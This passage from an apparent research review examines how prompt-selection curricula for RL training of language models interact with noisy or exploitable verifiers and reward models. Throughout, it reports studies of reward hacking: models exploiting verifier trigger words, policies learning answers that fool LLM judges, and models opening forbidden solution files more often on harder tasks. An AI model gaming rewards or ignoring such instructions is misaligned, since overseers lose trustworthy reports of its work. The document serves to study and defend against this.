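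Developers can measure this part of the error by scoring the same response repeatedly. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, writes the variance within a group as

Var(r) = σ²_comp + σ²_judge

where the first term is the variance of the responses' expected scores and the second is the noise from scoring again. Subtracting the second from the total leaves the first, and the ratio of the two indicates whether a judge is consistent enough to train with. *Thomson* uses this ratio to compare judge models and grading instructions, not to select prompts. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates judge error from the spread of scores under variations that preserve the meaning. It concludes that the error affects GRPO when it is large relative to the true differences within a group.

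Some experimental evidence suggests that removing noise from a selection score works. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. They wanted to find questions on which good system prompts earn clearly higher rewards than bad ones, but sampling noise makes these questions hard to identify. If sixteen system prompts all have a true pass rate of 0.5, testing each with two responses still gives an expected variance of 0.117 between their scores. With 128 responses each, this drops to 0.002.

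Gao and colleagues therefore estimated the sampling variance and subtracted it. When they trained on ten competition mathematics questions one at a time, the questions with more remaining variance gave larger improvements. Training on all 30 questions from AIME 2024 brought no improvement, while training on the best two produced a system prompt that also helped on other reasoning benchmarks. A rule checked the answers against a key, so the noise came from sampling responses, not from errors in the reward.

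Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove a blind spot such as a judge's tendency to overrate long answers, because the bias is present in every call. The bias therefore ends up in σ²_comp, the part of the variance that counts as signal.

### Errors that depend on the response

Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to any response with a bulleted list, whatever its quality. If f is the share of rollouts with a list, this bonus alone contributes a variance of 4f(1 − f), which is 0.19 when 5% or 95% of rollouts have a list and 1.0 when half do. The variance of a pass/fail reward follows the same curve, so a selector that favors mixed results will also pick prompts on which the policy sometimes uses lists. Training then makes lists more common, because the rollouts that have them get higher advantages.

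The effect on true reward depends on whether responses with lists tend to be better or worse than average. Here Cov(t, e) equals the bonus times f times the difference between the average quality of responses with lists and the overall average. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related quantity, the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, calculated from true rewards, of the outputs that contain the feature.

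Egashira and colleagues tested its effect by deliberately damaging an accurate verifier. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that let them track the true reward at every step. With the accurate verifier, the pass rate rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. They then made the verifier accept any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and mostly went on to reason correctly, but the true reward levelled off below that of the clean run. When the word was "python", the models wrote code-like text with made-up output, and the true reward fell to nearly zero. Gupta and Joshi list final pass rates of 85.6% for clean training, 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python".

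Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with many three-token phrases. Phrases that were common at the start and went with worse answers led to collapse, while common phrases that went with better answers usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with worse answers became rarer still and did little damage. So a harmful exploit doesn't necessarily spread just because the verifier rewards it. But these models could already solve about a fifth of the problems, so correct answers were earning rewards too, and the result may not carry over to prompts where correct answers are very rare.

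The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one led to a plateau. Accepting only answers within that distance on one side produced fewer false positives at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B, apparently because one-sided errors taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

A verifier that rejects correct answers can also teach models odd habits. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though more slowly. In these tests, false negatives delayed learning, while false positives that the models could trigger stopped or reversed it.

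### Pass-or-fail rewards

With a verifier, the same decomposition takes a simpler form. Let s be the share of rollouts that are truly correct, a the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. The share that earns a reward is q = (1 − b)s + a(1 − s), and the variance is q(1 − q). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, split this exactly into

Var(r) = s × b(1 − b) + (1 − s) × a(1 − a) + s(1 − s) × J², where J = 1 − a − b

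The first term is the variation in verdicts among correct answers, and the second is the same for wrong answers. Only the third term comes from the difference between correct and wrong answers. It includes the square of J, the factor by which random errors shrink the learning signal.

If the policy never solves a prompt and the false positive rate is 0.3, the first and third terms are zero, and the second gives a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, with an accurate verifier, has a variance of 0.09. Ranking by variance places the unsolved prompt well above this one. SPEED-RL's screening with four rollouts would keep the unsolved prompt 75% of the time.

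False negatives have the same effect on prompts that the policy has mastered. If the verifier rejects 30% of correct answers at random, a prompt with a true pass rate of 100% also has a reward variance of 0.21, so the curriculum keeps selecting it after the policy has nothing left to learn from it.

### Which difficulty teaches fastest when the verifier errs?

Rad and colleagues use a simplified model to work out how quickly a prompt teaches the policy. They treat a prompt as a choice between a few approaches, some correct and some wrong, and assume that the verifier's error rates are the same for all approaches of each kind. For small steps, GRPO then increases the share of correct answers at a speed proportional to

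J × [s(1 − s)]² / √(q(1 − q))

The square root is the standard deviation of the rewards. With an accurate verifier, the expression simplifies to [s(1 − s)]^(3/2). It peaks at 0.125 when the policy solves the prompt half the time, which agrees with the earlier arguments for a pass rate near one half.

If false positives and false negatives both occur at rate δ, the best prompts are still those with a true pass rate of one half, and reward variance also peaks there. So if this rate is the same for all prompts, a selector that favors high variance still picks prompts of the right difficulty, and the errors only reduce the speed of training. The peak speed drops to (1 − 2δ)/8, which is 0.1 at an error rate of 10% and zero at 50%.

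Unequal error rates are a bigger problem. The table applies the formula to a verifier that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and never rejects a correct one.

| True pass rate | Reward variance | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.058 |
| 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.092 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.022 |

The policy learns fastest on prompts with a true pass rate of 0.53, slightly easier than before. Reward variance peaks at a pass rate of 0.29, so a selector that favors high variance would choose harder prompts, on which the policy learns 37% more slowly. A prompt that the policy never solves has almost the same variance as the prompt it learns from fastest. If the false positive rate reaches one half, variance is highest on the prompts that the policy never solves. With false negatives alone, the selector would instead choose prompts that are too easy.

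These statements about difficulty are derivations, but Rad and colleagues did test the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping verdicts. They ran each setting five times, with two passes through the data per run. The model initially solved about 12.8% of validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
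|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

As predicted, the policy improved when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. The theory also predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same final accuracy, but the runs were too short to test that. At the same J, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The speed formula is consistent with this result early in training. For a prompt with a pass rate of 12.8%, it gives a speed about 2.3 times higher with the false negatives than with the false positives. The theory predicts the reverse much later in training, because accuracy approaches 100% faster if the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

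Random errors can also lower the final result. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty for drifting from the original model, training settles at a point that depends on J. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training. In them, random flips lowered the result by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of that drop may have come from leaving out the usual cap on update size.

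A larger limitation is that the model leaves out errors the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a corresponding theory for such errors under group-relative training.

### How an exploit spreads

A small example shows what selection might do in that case. Suppose the policy genuinely solves a prompt in 2% of rollouts and sometimes uses a trick that the verifier always accepts. For simplicity, assume the share of genuine solutions stays at 2% as the trick becomes more common.

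| Rollouts using the trick | Rollouts rewarded | Reward variance | Chance of mixed rewards among eight rollouts | Cov(r, t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.02 | 15% | 0.0196 |
| 5% | 7% | 0.07 | 44% | 0.0186 |
| 48% | 50% | 0.25 | 99% | 0.0100 |
| 97% | 99% | 0.01 | 8% | 0.0002 |

At first, the prompt looks too hard and a selector mostly ignores it. Once the trick appears, the variance rises and the prompt gets more training. When half of the rollouts earn a reward, the variance is at its maximum, although the policy is no better at solving the prompt. The last column, which measures how strongly training favours honest solutions, has fallen by about half.

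After that, the variance collapses. When 97% of rollouts use the trick, the prompt looks mastered, and the selector stops choosing it. More training on the prompt with the same verifier wouldn't help, because almost every rollout gets the same reward. The selector has therefore concentrated training on the prompt while the trick was spreading, and the policy still uses the trick after the selector stops.

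Assuming a constant honest share is probably too optimistic. Rad and colleagues find that when several approaches are correct, GRPO eventually concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. Their equations depend on what the verifier accepts, so a wrong approach that it always accepts should compete just as a correct one does. On this reading, a trick initially used in 5% of rollouts would beat a single honest method used in 2%, but lose to an honest method used in 30%. Hard prompts would then be the most vulnerable, and false positives make selectors favour harder prompts.

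Part of this sequence has appeared in experiments. When Egashira and colleagues made their verifier accept approximately correct answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned a reward, and learning stalled. However, they didn't use a selector to choose problems, so their results don't show that selection speeds up an exploit's spread. Their faulty verifier also accepted the same kinds of error on every problem. An exploit that works everywhere may raise the reward variance of all prompts at about the same time, which would leave a selector little basis for favouring any of them. Selection should matter more when an exploit works only on certain prompts.

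Egashira and colleagues also tried switching periodically to the accurate verifier. Using it every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept the trick and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A selector that chose prompts by their reward variance under the faulty verifier could weaken this remedy. It would rarely pick prompts on which the model already used the trick in nearly every response, so the accurate verifier would seldom score them.

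## Where do reward models fail, and do selectors favour those prompts?

Researchers need true rewards to compare a reward model with to see where it fails, but human judgements are too slow and expensive to collect throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model in place of the humans.

### Overoptimization against a gold standard

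A fixed "gold" reward model labels pairs of responses, and a "proxy" reward model learns from those labels. The policy then trains against the proxy. The gold model also scores the policy's responses, but those scores aren't used in training. This setup treats the gold score as the true reward, so any disagreement between the two models is the proxy's error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized against the proxy in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each had moved from the original policy by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d for its square root, the change in gold reward follows

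best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both gold reward curves rise from zero, peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak.

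The constants change smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the curve for one reward model can be predicted from the curves for others. Larger policies gained less from training, but they overoptimized by about the same amount and peaked at about the same distance. A penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that hacking was more pronounced when the proxy had less training data or when a quarter of its labels were random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had also varied the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*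 (2026) notes that they didn't derive an explicit law for its effect.

The decline can be drastic. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B against a learned reward model with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates its baseline with a separate network. After one pass through the data, a judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's only 0.4% of the time. Strengthening the KL penalty lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. This is compatible with the 2022 result, because a stronger penalty can stop a policy earlier on the same curve.

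Fu and colleagues also found that training was riskier where rewards were already high. They therefore passed rewards through a function that flattens at the top, which raised the win rate to about 71% after correcting for length. The benefit was smaller with GRPO. If reward models are least reliable at the top of their range, this matters for eva, which uses each prompt's best score to determine how often to select it. But these experiments compare policies or reward levels averaged over many prompts, so they don't show which prompts the errors come from.

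### Errors that the policy can trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from a verifier error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

| Error in the reward | Could the policy exploit it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped rewards on 40% of questions | No | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without flips |
| Unit tests that accept some wrong programs | Not in this experiment | Training reward up 8.4 points, held-out accuracy almost unchanged |
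| A judge that accepts stock opening phrases | Yes | 94% of outputs became one such phrase |
| A judge that accepts some empty answers | Yes | 5 of 10 training runs collapsed |
| An evaluator that the policy can overwrite | Yes | 99.9% of rollouts cheated and 1.2% of problems were solved |

Rare examples of hacking in the training data can be enough to make a model start hacking. In one study in the survey, researchers first trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained a hack. During reinforcement learning, two of the models began hacking within 100 steps and their true reward collapsed. In another experiment, a trigger that worked only half the time did not spread, because using it brought too little advantage.

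The studies use different models and tasks, so the rows show the direction of each effect better than its relative size. In one exception, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, even though those errors could not be exploited. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

A selector could therefore choose prompts with fewer errors overall and still do harm if those errors share a trigger. However, Gupta and Joshi note that policies able to modify their own verifier hack most readily when honest rewards are scarce. Selectors that drop unsolvable prompts may therefore reduce hacking, provided that the successes on the remaining prompts are real.

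Which prompts a selector favours also depends on whether the verifier tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If these rates were the same for every prompt, reward variance would peak at a true pass rate of 56% with the rule-based checker and 33% with the language model. A selector that favours high-variance prompts would therefore choose considerably harder prompts with the language model.

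### Are verifiers less reliable on hard problems?

However, error rates vary by prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no access to reference answers. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest. They also report that its true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger.

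Both findings come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 open models and GPT-4o on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. Every model answered each problem 64 times and judged a sample of answers from all the others. The paper measured a problem's difficulty by its average pass rate across all the models.

The 49.0% and 0.6% appear to come from a chart of GPT-4o's verdicts, but across model families and subjects, verifiers recognized correct answers more reliably as problems got easier. A likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject correct answers when their own solution is wrong. But only 39.1% of the wrongful rejections in the hard set contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution, so this explains just part of the problem.

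Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict wrongly accepted answers more often on harder problems. Ordinary models showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Suppose a verifier rejects 49% of correct answers on a hard prompt and 0.6% on an easy one, and accepts 30% of wrong answers on both. The policy solves the hard prompt 20% of the time and the easy one 80% of the time, so with an accurate verifier both would have the same reward variance. The formula from Rad and colleagues gives a measured variance of 0.225 on the hard prompt and 0.124 on the easy one. A selector that favours high variance would therefore pick the hard prompt, where the difference between right and wrong answers accounts for only 3% of the variance, compared with 62% on the easy one.

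This example combines numbers from different settings, and selectors don't usually aim for the hardest problems. The results closest to their usual target are for problems with an average pass rate between 0.4 and 0.5, where verifiers that were better at solving the problems were also clearly better at judging answers. In mathematics, the average of Qwen3-32B's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers reached about 0.75. On problems with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.3, that average levelled off at around 0.65, however capable the verifier was.

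An average of 0.75 gives a J of 0.5, and 0.65 gives a J of 0.3, so random errors would shrink the learning signal by 50% on the medium problems and by 70% on the hard ones. A selector that moves training from hard to medium problems would therefore get more reliable rewards, while one that moves it away from easy problems would probably get less reliable ones. But the pass rates in this study are averages over 15 models, whereas a selector uses the pass rate of a single policy.

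The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 also comes from comparing different models. Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B in one case and by Qwen3-32B in the other. Wrong answers from Qwen3-32B, the stronger model, contained fewer contradictions and arithmetic slips that would reveal the error. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with nearly all verifiers, so a policy that improves during training may well become harder to judge. But they did not follow a single policy through training, and a policy can improve while changing less than these two models differ from each other.

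### A policy that learns to convince its judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) did follow policies through training. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and then judged them without seeing the answer key. DPO then trained it to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected. Each of the two rounds used 128 questions.

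Zhou measured true accuracy with an exact-match check against the answer key and never showed the result to the policy or the judge. Zhou also suppressed the policy's reasoning by asking for short, structured answers, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three seeds, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards, nearly the rate at which it accepted correct ones. When Zhou used exact matches as the reward instead, the judge's pass rate stayed about the same and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the inflation came from the judge's rewards, not from DPO itself.

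Other judges, which had played no part in training, also accepted more of the wrong answers. These figures are from one seed:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Judges from all three families must accept | 44% | 55% |

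Averaged over three seeds, the ensemble in the last row accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. Using the ensemble as the training reward didn't solve the problem either, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

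Llama's smaller increase suggests that some of the learned errors were specific to Qwen and Gemma, but a large part carried over to Llama. Comparing several judges would therefore not reliably reveal which prompts have inflated rewards. Having the judge write its own answer first worked far better, reducing how often it accepted wrong answers to about 1%.

The results also vary with the policy. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose in three of five seeds. With Llama-3.1-8B the effect was weaker, because its judge initially accepted only 13% of wrong answers.

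Zhou didn't set out to study curricula, but the experiment includes a simple form of prompt selection. DPO needed one accepted and one rejected answer, so training used only questions on which the judge accepted some of the four answers and rejected others. SPEED-RL's screening also keeps only questions with mixed rewards. Reward hacking still occurred in Zhou's experiment, so such a filter does not prevent it. We can't tell whether the filter made the hacking worse, because every training run used it.

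### What the accuracy bound allows

With s again for true accuracy and a and b for the false positive and false negative rates, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

gap = a(1 − s) − bs ≤ 1 − s

For any judge, the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because only wrong answers can inflate the pass rate. Training brought the gap close to this limit where accuracy was low. With short answers, the gap was 0.735 and the limit, calculated from accuracy before training, was 0.791. When the policy could reason before answering, accuracy was 0.836, the limit was 0.164 and the gap was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where base accuracy was 0.893, the judge's pass rate was slightly lower than the policy's accuracy.

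If a selector holds true accuracy near one half, the gap can be at most about 0.5. This can reduce or increase the room for reward hacking, depending on how hard the original prompts were. If they were as hard as Zhou's short-answer questions, selection would lower the limit from about 0.8 to 0.5. If they were as easy as the questions answered with reasoning, selection would raise it from 0.16 to 0.5.

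In practice, a selector usually holds the measured pass rate near one half. The gap is then 0.5 minus the true accuracy, and it depends on how many wrong answers the judge accepts. For a judge that never rejects a correct answer, the figures are:

| False positive rate | True accuracy when half of the rollouts pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 |

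If a judge accepts more than half of the wrong answers to a prompt, the measured pass rate on that prompt can't be as low as 50%. Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers overall, even before training, so a selector aiming for a measured pass rate of 50% would have steered training toward prompts with fewer false positives than average.

That protection weakens as the policy learns to produce answers the judge accepts. The selector then switches to other prompts, as in the earlier example of a spreading trick, and the gap on the prompts it dropped can grow toward 1 − s. A developer who checks only the currently selected prompts would miss that gap.

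### Do models cheat more on hard tasks?

A false positive affects training only if the policy produces a response that triggers it, so it matters whether models look for exploits more often on some tasks than on others. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games and automatically recorded when a model used them. The shortcuts included a bug in the game's code and a file containing the solution.

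They tested five models on the word game Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. Each model played each game ten times at each of five difficulty levels. For most pairs of model and game, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. The shortcuts were available at every level, so the increase reflects a change in the models' behaviour rather than more opportunities to cheat.

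Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In a separate test of ten consecutive Wordle games, models that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) found a similar pattern on 89 realistic command-line tasks. The researchers left the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the model could open but was told not to explore. Even with a general warning against exploiting vulnerabilities, the models cheated more on harder tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the forbidden files on 15.9% of tasks with the warning and 34.5% without it.

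Difficulty here means the average time models took on a task. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a longer attempt gives a model more time to come across the folder. But half of the models' first hacks came in the first quarter of an attempt, so extra time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Like the trick in the earlier example, this kind of cheating could make a selector more likely to choose a hard task by raising the task's reward variance. But both benchmarks tested finished models, and neither rewarded them for cheating or trained them on selected tasks.

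Ambiguous tasks may be another weak point. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. With a crude reward that favoured refusals, the rate of reward hacking was 42.6% on clear cases and 48.1% on ambiguous ones for a 2-billion-parameter model, and 33.2% and 39.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model. A reward that also checked answers lowered all four rates but left a gap of 3 to 5 points between clear and ambiguous cases.

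Yao and colleagues cite Heckel and colleagues for the claim that reinforcement learning naturally focuses on ambiguous prompts. If so, training would emphasize the prompts where this reward was weakest even without a selector. In their experiment, Yao and colleagues compare two kinds of data but do not test a selector that chooses between them.

### Hackable coding tasks and passable ones

Selectors would also favour faulty prompts if the faults made tasks easier to pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software and unit tests check the fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution.

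In the first of three runs, 28 of the 49 tasks were hackable. Rajan then looked up how 134 publicly submitted systems had performed on the same tasks. On average, they passed 63.5% of the hackable tasks and 25.7% of the others. Among tasks that human raters considered equally difficult, the gap was still 28.6 percentage points, and 130 of the 134 systems did better on the hackable tasks.

Much of this gap exists because some tasks are so hard, or have such demanding tests, that the attacker couldn't pass them either honestly or by cheating. These tasks can't count as hackable, and other systems tend to fail them too. When Rajan compared the 32 tasks that the attacker could pass with the rest, the gap was 27.1 points, almost as large as before.

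To separate the two effects, Rajan drew random sets of tasks that matched the hackable ones in difficulty and in whether the attacker could pass them. In 9% of the draws, the gap was at least as large as for the hackable tasks. Combining three attacker runs lowered this share to 1.4%. Weak tests therefore seem to raise pass rates somewhat, but most of the original gap reflects which tasks are passable.

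A selector doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If it drops every task that the attacker couldn't pass, the hackable share of the remaining tasks rises from 28 of 49 (57%) to 28 of 32 (88%). This would happen even if weak tests had no effect on pass rates. The comparison is imperfect because a policy in training may not pass the same tasks as the attacker. Still, tasks that nobody can pass are useless for training, and removing them concentrates training on tasks with hackable tests.

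Not every hackable task is dangerous. The attacker saw part of the reference solution, and without it only 32% of tasks were hackable on average. Some patches that differ from the reference may also be valid. For just 22% of tasks, the attacker found a patch that behaved differently from the reference in a case the task described.

Models also don't necessarily exploit the weaknesses available to them. Rajan's review confirmed that 12 (0.9%) of 1,344 passing patches from leading models on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, were wrong. It also judged 6.9% to be wrong in a sample of 873 training examples for an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests but differed from the reference solution. Other models made these judgements, and Rajan describes the DeepSWE count as a lower bound. Still, the figures suggest that the share of tasks that can be hacked is much larger than the share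 of passing solutions that are wrong.

### Does reward variance predict reward model error?

The most direct test for learned reward models would be to sample several responses to each prompt from one policy, score them with the reward model, and check whether the scores match human ratings or gold rewards less closely on prompts with high reward variance. I found no study that does this.

Razin and colleagues compared variance and accuracy across reward models, but not across prompts. *Poolwise* examined the average reward for each prompt instead of its variance. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, these averages correlated with average human ratings at only 0.22 to 0.31 when the two sets of averages came from different responses to the same prompts. This matters for a selector that uses average reward, but it doesn't resolve the question about variance.

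*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy on different categories of prompts predicts the regret of the resulting policy. It found that testing more responses per prompt can improve the prediction, which suggests that a study of variance should also test more responses per prompt.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) provides evidence that reward models are more reliable on some prompts than on others. It trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared how far each scored the better response above the worse one. The variance of this difference across the ten models averaged 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error, though, because all ten models can make the same mistake.

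*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) comes closest to measuring reward model reliability directly. Its method, PF-PPO, samples several responses to a prompt and uses their reward ranking to decide which ones to train on, because the reward model is more reliable at some reward levels than at others. For each filtering rule, the paper calculates R², the share of variance in actual scores that the rewards explain. Rules with a higher R² generally produced better policies. But PF-PPO filters responses to a given prompt, so its rules don't indicate which prompts to choose.

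Prompts with high reward variance could have either the most or the least reliable rewards, depending on whether prompts differ more in the spread of quality or in the size of the errors. Suppose the errors are independent of quality and have a standard deviation of 0.5 on every prompt. As the standard deviation of true quality rises from 0.2 to 1.0, the correlation between measured and true reward rises from 0.37 to 0.89, so high-variance prompts have the most reliable rewards. If quality instead has a standard deviation of 0.5 on every prompt and that of the errors rises from 0.2 to 1.0, the correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.45, and high-variance prompts have the least reliable rewards.

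A study would also need a measure of error that doesn't simply rise with reward variance. Errors contribute to that variance, so high-variance prompts will tend to have larger errors even if their rewards rank responses better. The correlation between measured and true rewards within each prompt avoids this problem.

Suitable data already exist. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a set of 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, scored by both a gold reward model and proxies trained on its preferences. Researchers could use this dataset to calculate the reward variance and the within-prompt correlation for each prompt, then compare the prompts a selector would choose with those it would skip. Because the gold scores come from a model, they would still need to check the result against human ratings.

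## What did earlier automatic curricula in reinforcement learning show?

Researchers used curriculum generators to train agents in mazes, racing tracks and video games before applying them to language models. The reward in these simulations is correct by construction, because the program that runs the maze also checks whether the agent has reached the goal. The curricula still failed in several ways, so the selection of training tasks can cause problems even when the reward has no errors.

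### A teacher that looks for regret

A simulated maze has free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent. Each setting of these parameters is a level. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" for the problem of generating levels that suit the current agent. The program that chooses the levels is called the teacher, and the agent in training is called the student.

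A teacher that places blocks at random, a method called domain randomization, rarely produces anything like a maze. A teacher that minimizes the student's reward makes the level unsolvable by walling off the goal. Maximizing regret avoids this second problem, because regret is zero on unsolvable levels, as it is on levels the student has mastered.

Calculating regret requires the best obtainable score on each level, which developers usually don't know. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels. Both agents attempt each level several times, and the estimate is

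regret ≈ best antagonist return − average student return

where the return is the total reward from one attempt. The teacher and the antagonist earn rewards for raising this number, and the student for lowering it. Eva's gap between best and average has the same form, except that both numbers come from a single policy.

If faster solutions earn more reward, the antagonist scores highest on easy levels, so the teacher does best by proposing the easiest level that the student still fails. The levels then become harder as the student improves. On two difficult mazes designed by people, PAIRED's students succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Students of the reward-minimizing teacher succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random levels never succeeded.

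However, the estimate depends on the antagonist. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) applied PAIRED to a car-racing game and found that the teacher exploited differences between the two agents by producing tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The tracks became simpler during training, and the student ended up driving badly even on simple ones.

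### Estimating regret from prediction errors

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, took a different approach that needs no second agent. Their method replays earlier levels, favouring those on which the agent's predictions were furthest off. The predictions come from a value function V, which many reinforcement learning algorithms train alongside the policy to estimate the future return from a state. The error at step t is

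δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward, s_t is the state and γ is a discount on later rewards. For every step, the method adds up the errors from there to the end of the attempt, with less weight on later ones. The level's score is the average absolute size of these sums. Each sum is also an estimate of the advantage, so the method is a close relative of selecting prompts by absolute advantage.

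The reasoning resembles the case for a pass rate near one half. When an agent solves a level only some of the time, its returns keep changing and its predictions are inaccurate, but when it always fails, it correctly predicts failure and the errors are small.

On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, this selection raised returns on new levels by an average of 28% compared with choosing training levels uniformly. The gains were statistically significant in 10 of the games. They appeared only when the method also revisited levels the agent had not played for a long time, whose scores were out of date. Choosing informative levels can therefore work well when the reward is correct.

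The 2021 racing paper pointed out that the size of a value error doesn't generally correspond to regret. Jiang and colleagues replaced that measure with two scores. Positive value loss counts only the outcomes that were better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) averages R_max − V(s_t) over an attempt, where R_max is the highest return the agent has had on that level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still describes these two as the typical scores for level replay.

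### A regret score that tracks success

*No Regrets* (2024) tested whether these scores identify the levels that an agent can learn from. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues used a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using laser distance readings, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. For each level, they compared the scores with p(1 − p), where p is the success rate.

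MaxMC had no correlation with p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, and a slight correlation with p itself. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with p(1 − p), but its scores varied so much that many mastered levels also scored highly. Much of the agent's training therefore went to levels it could already solve.

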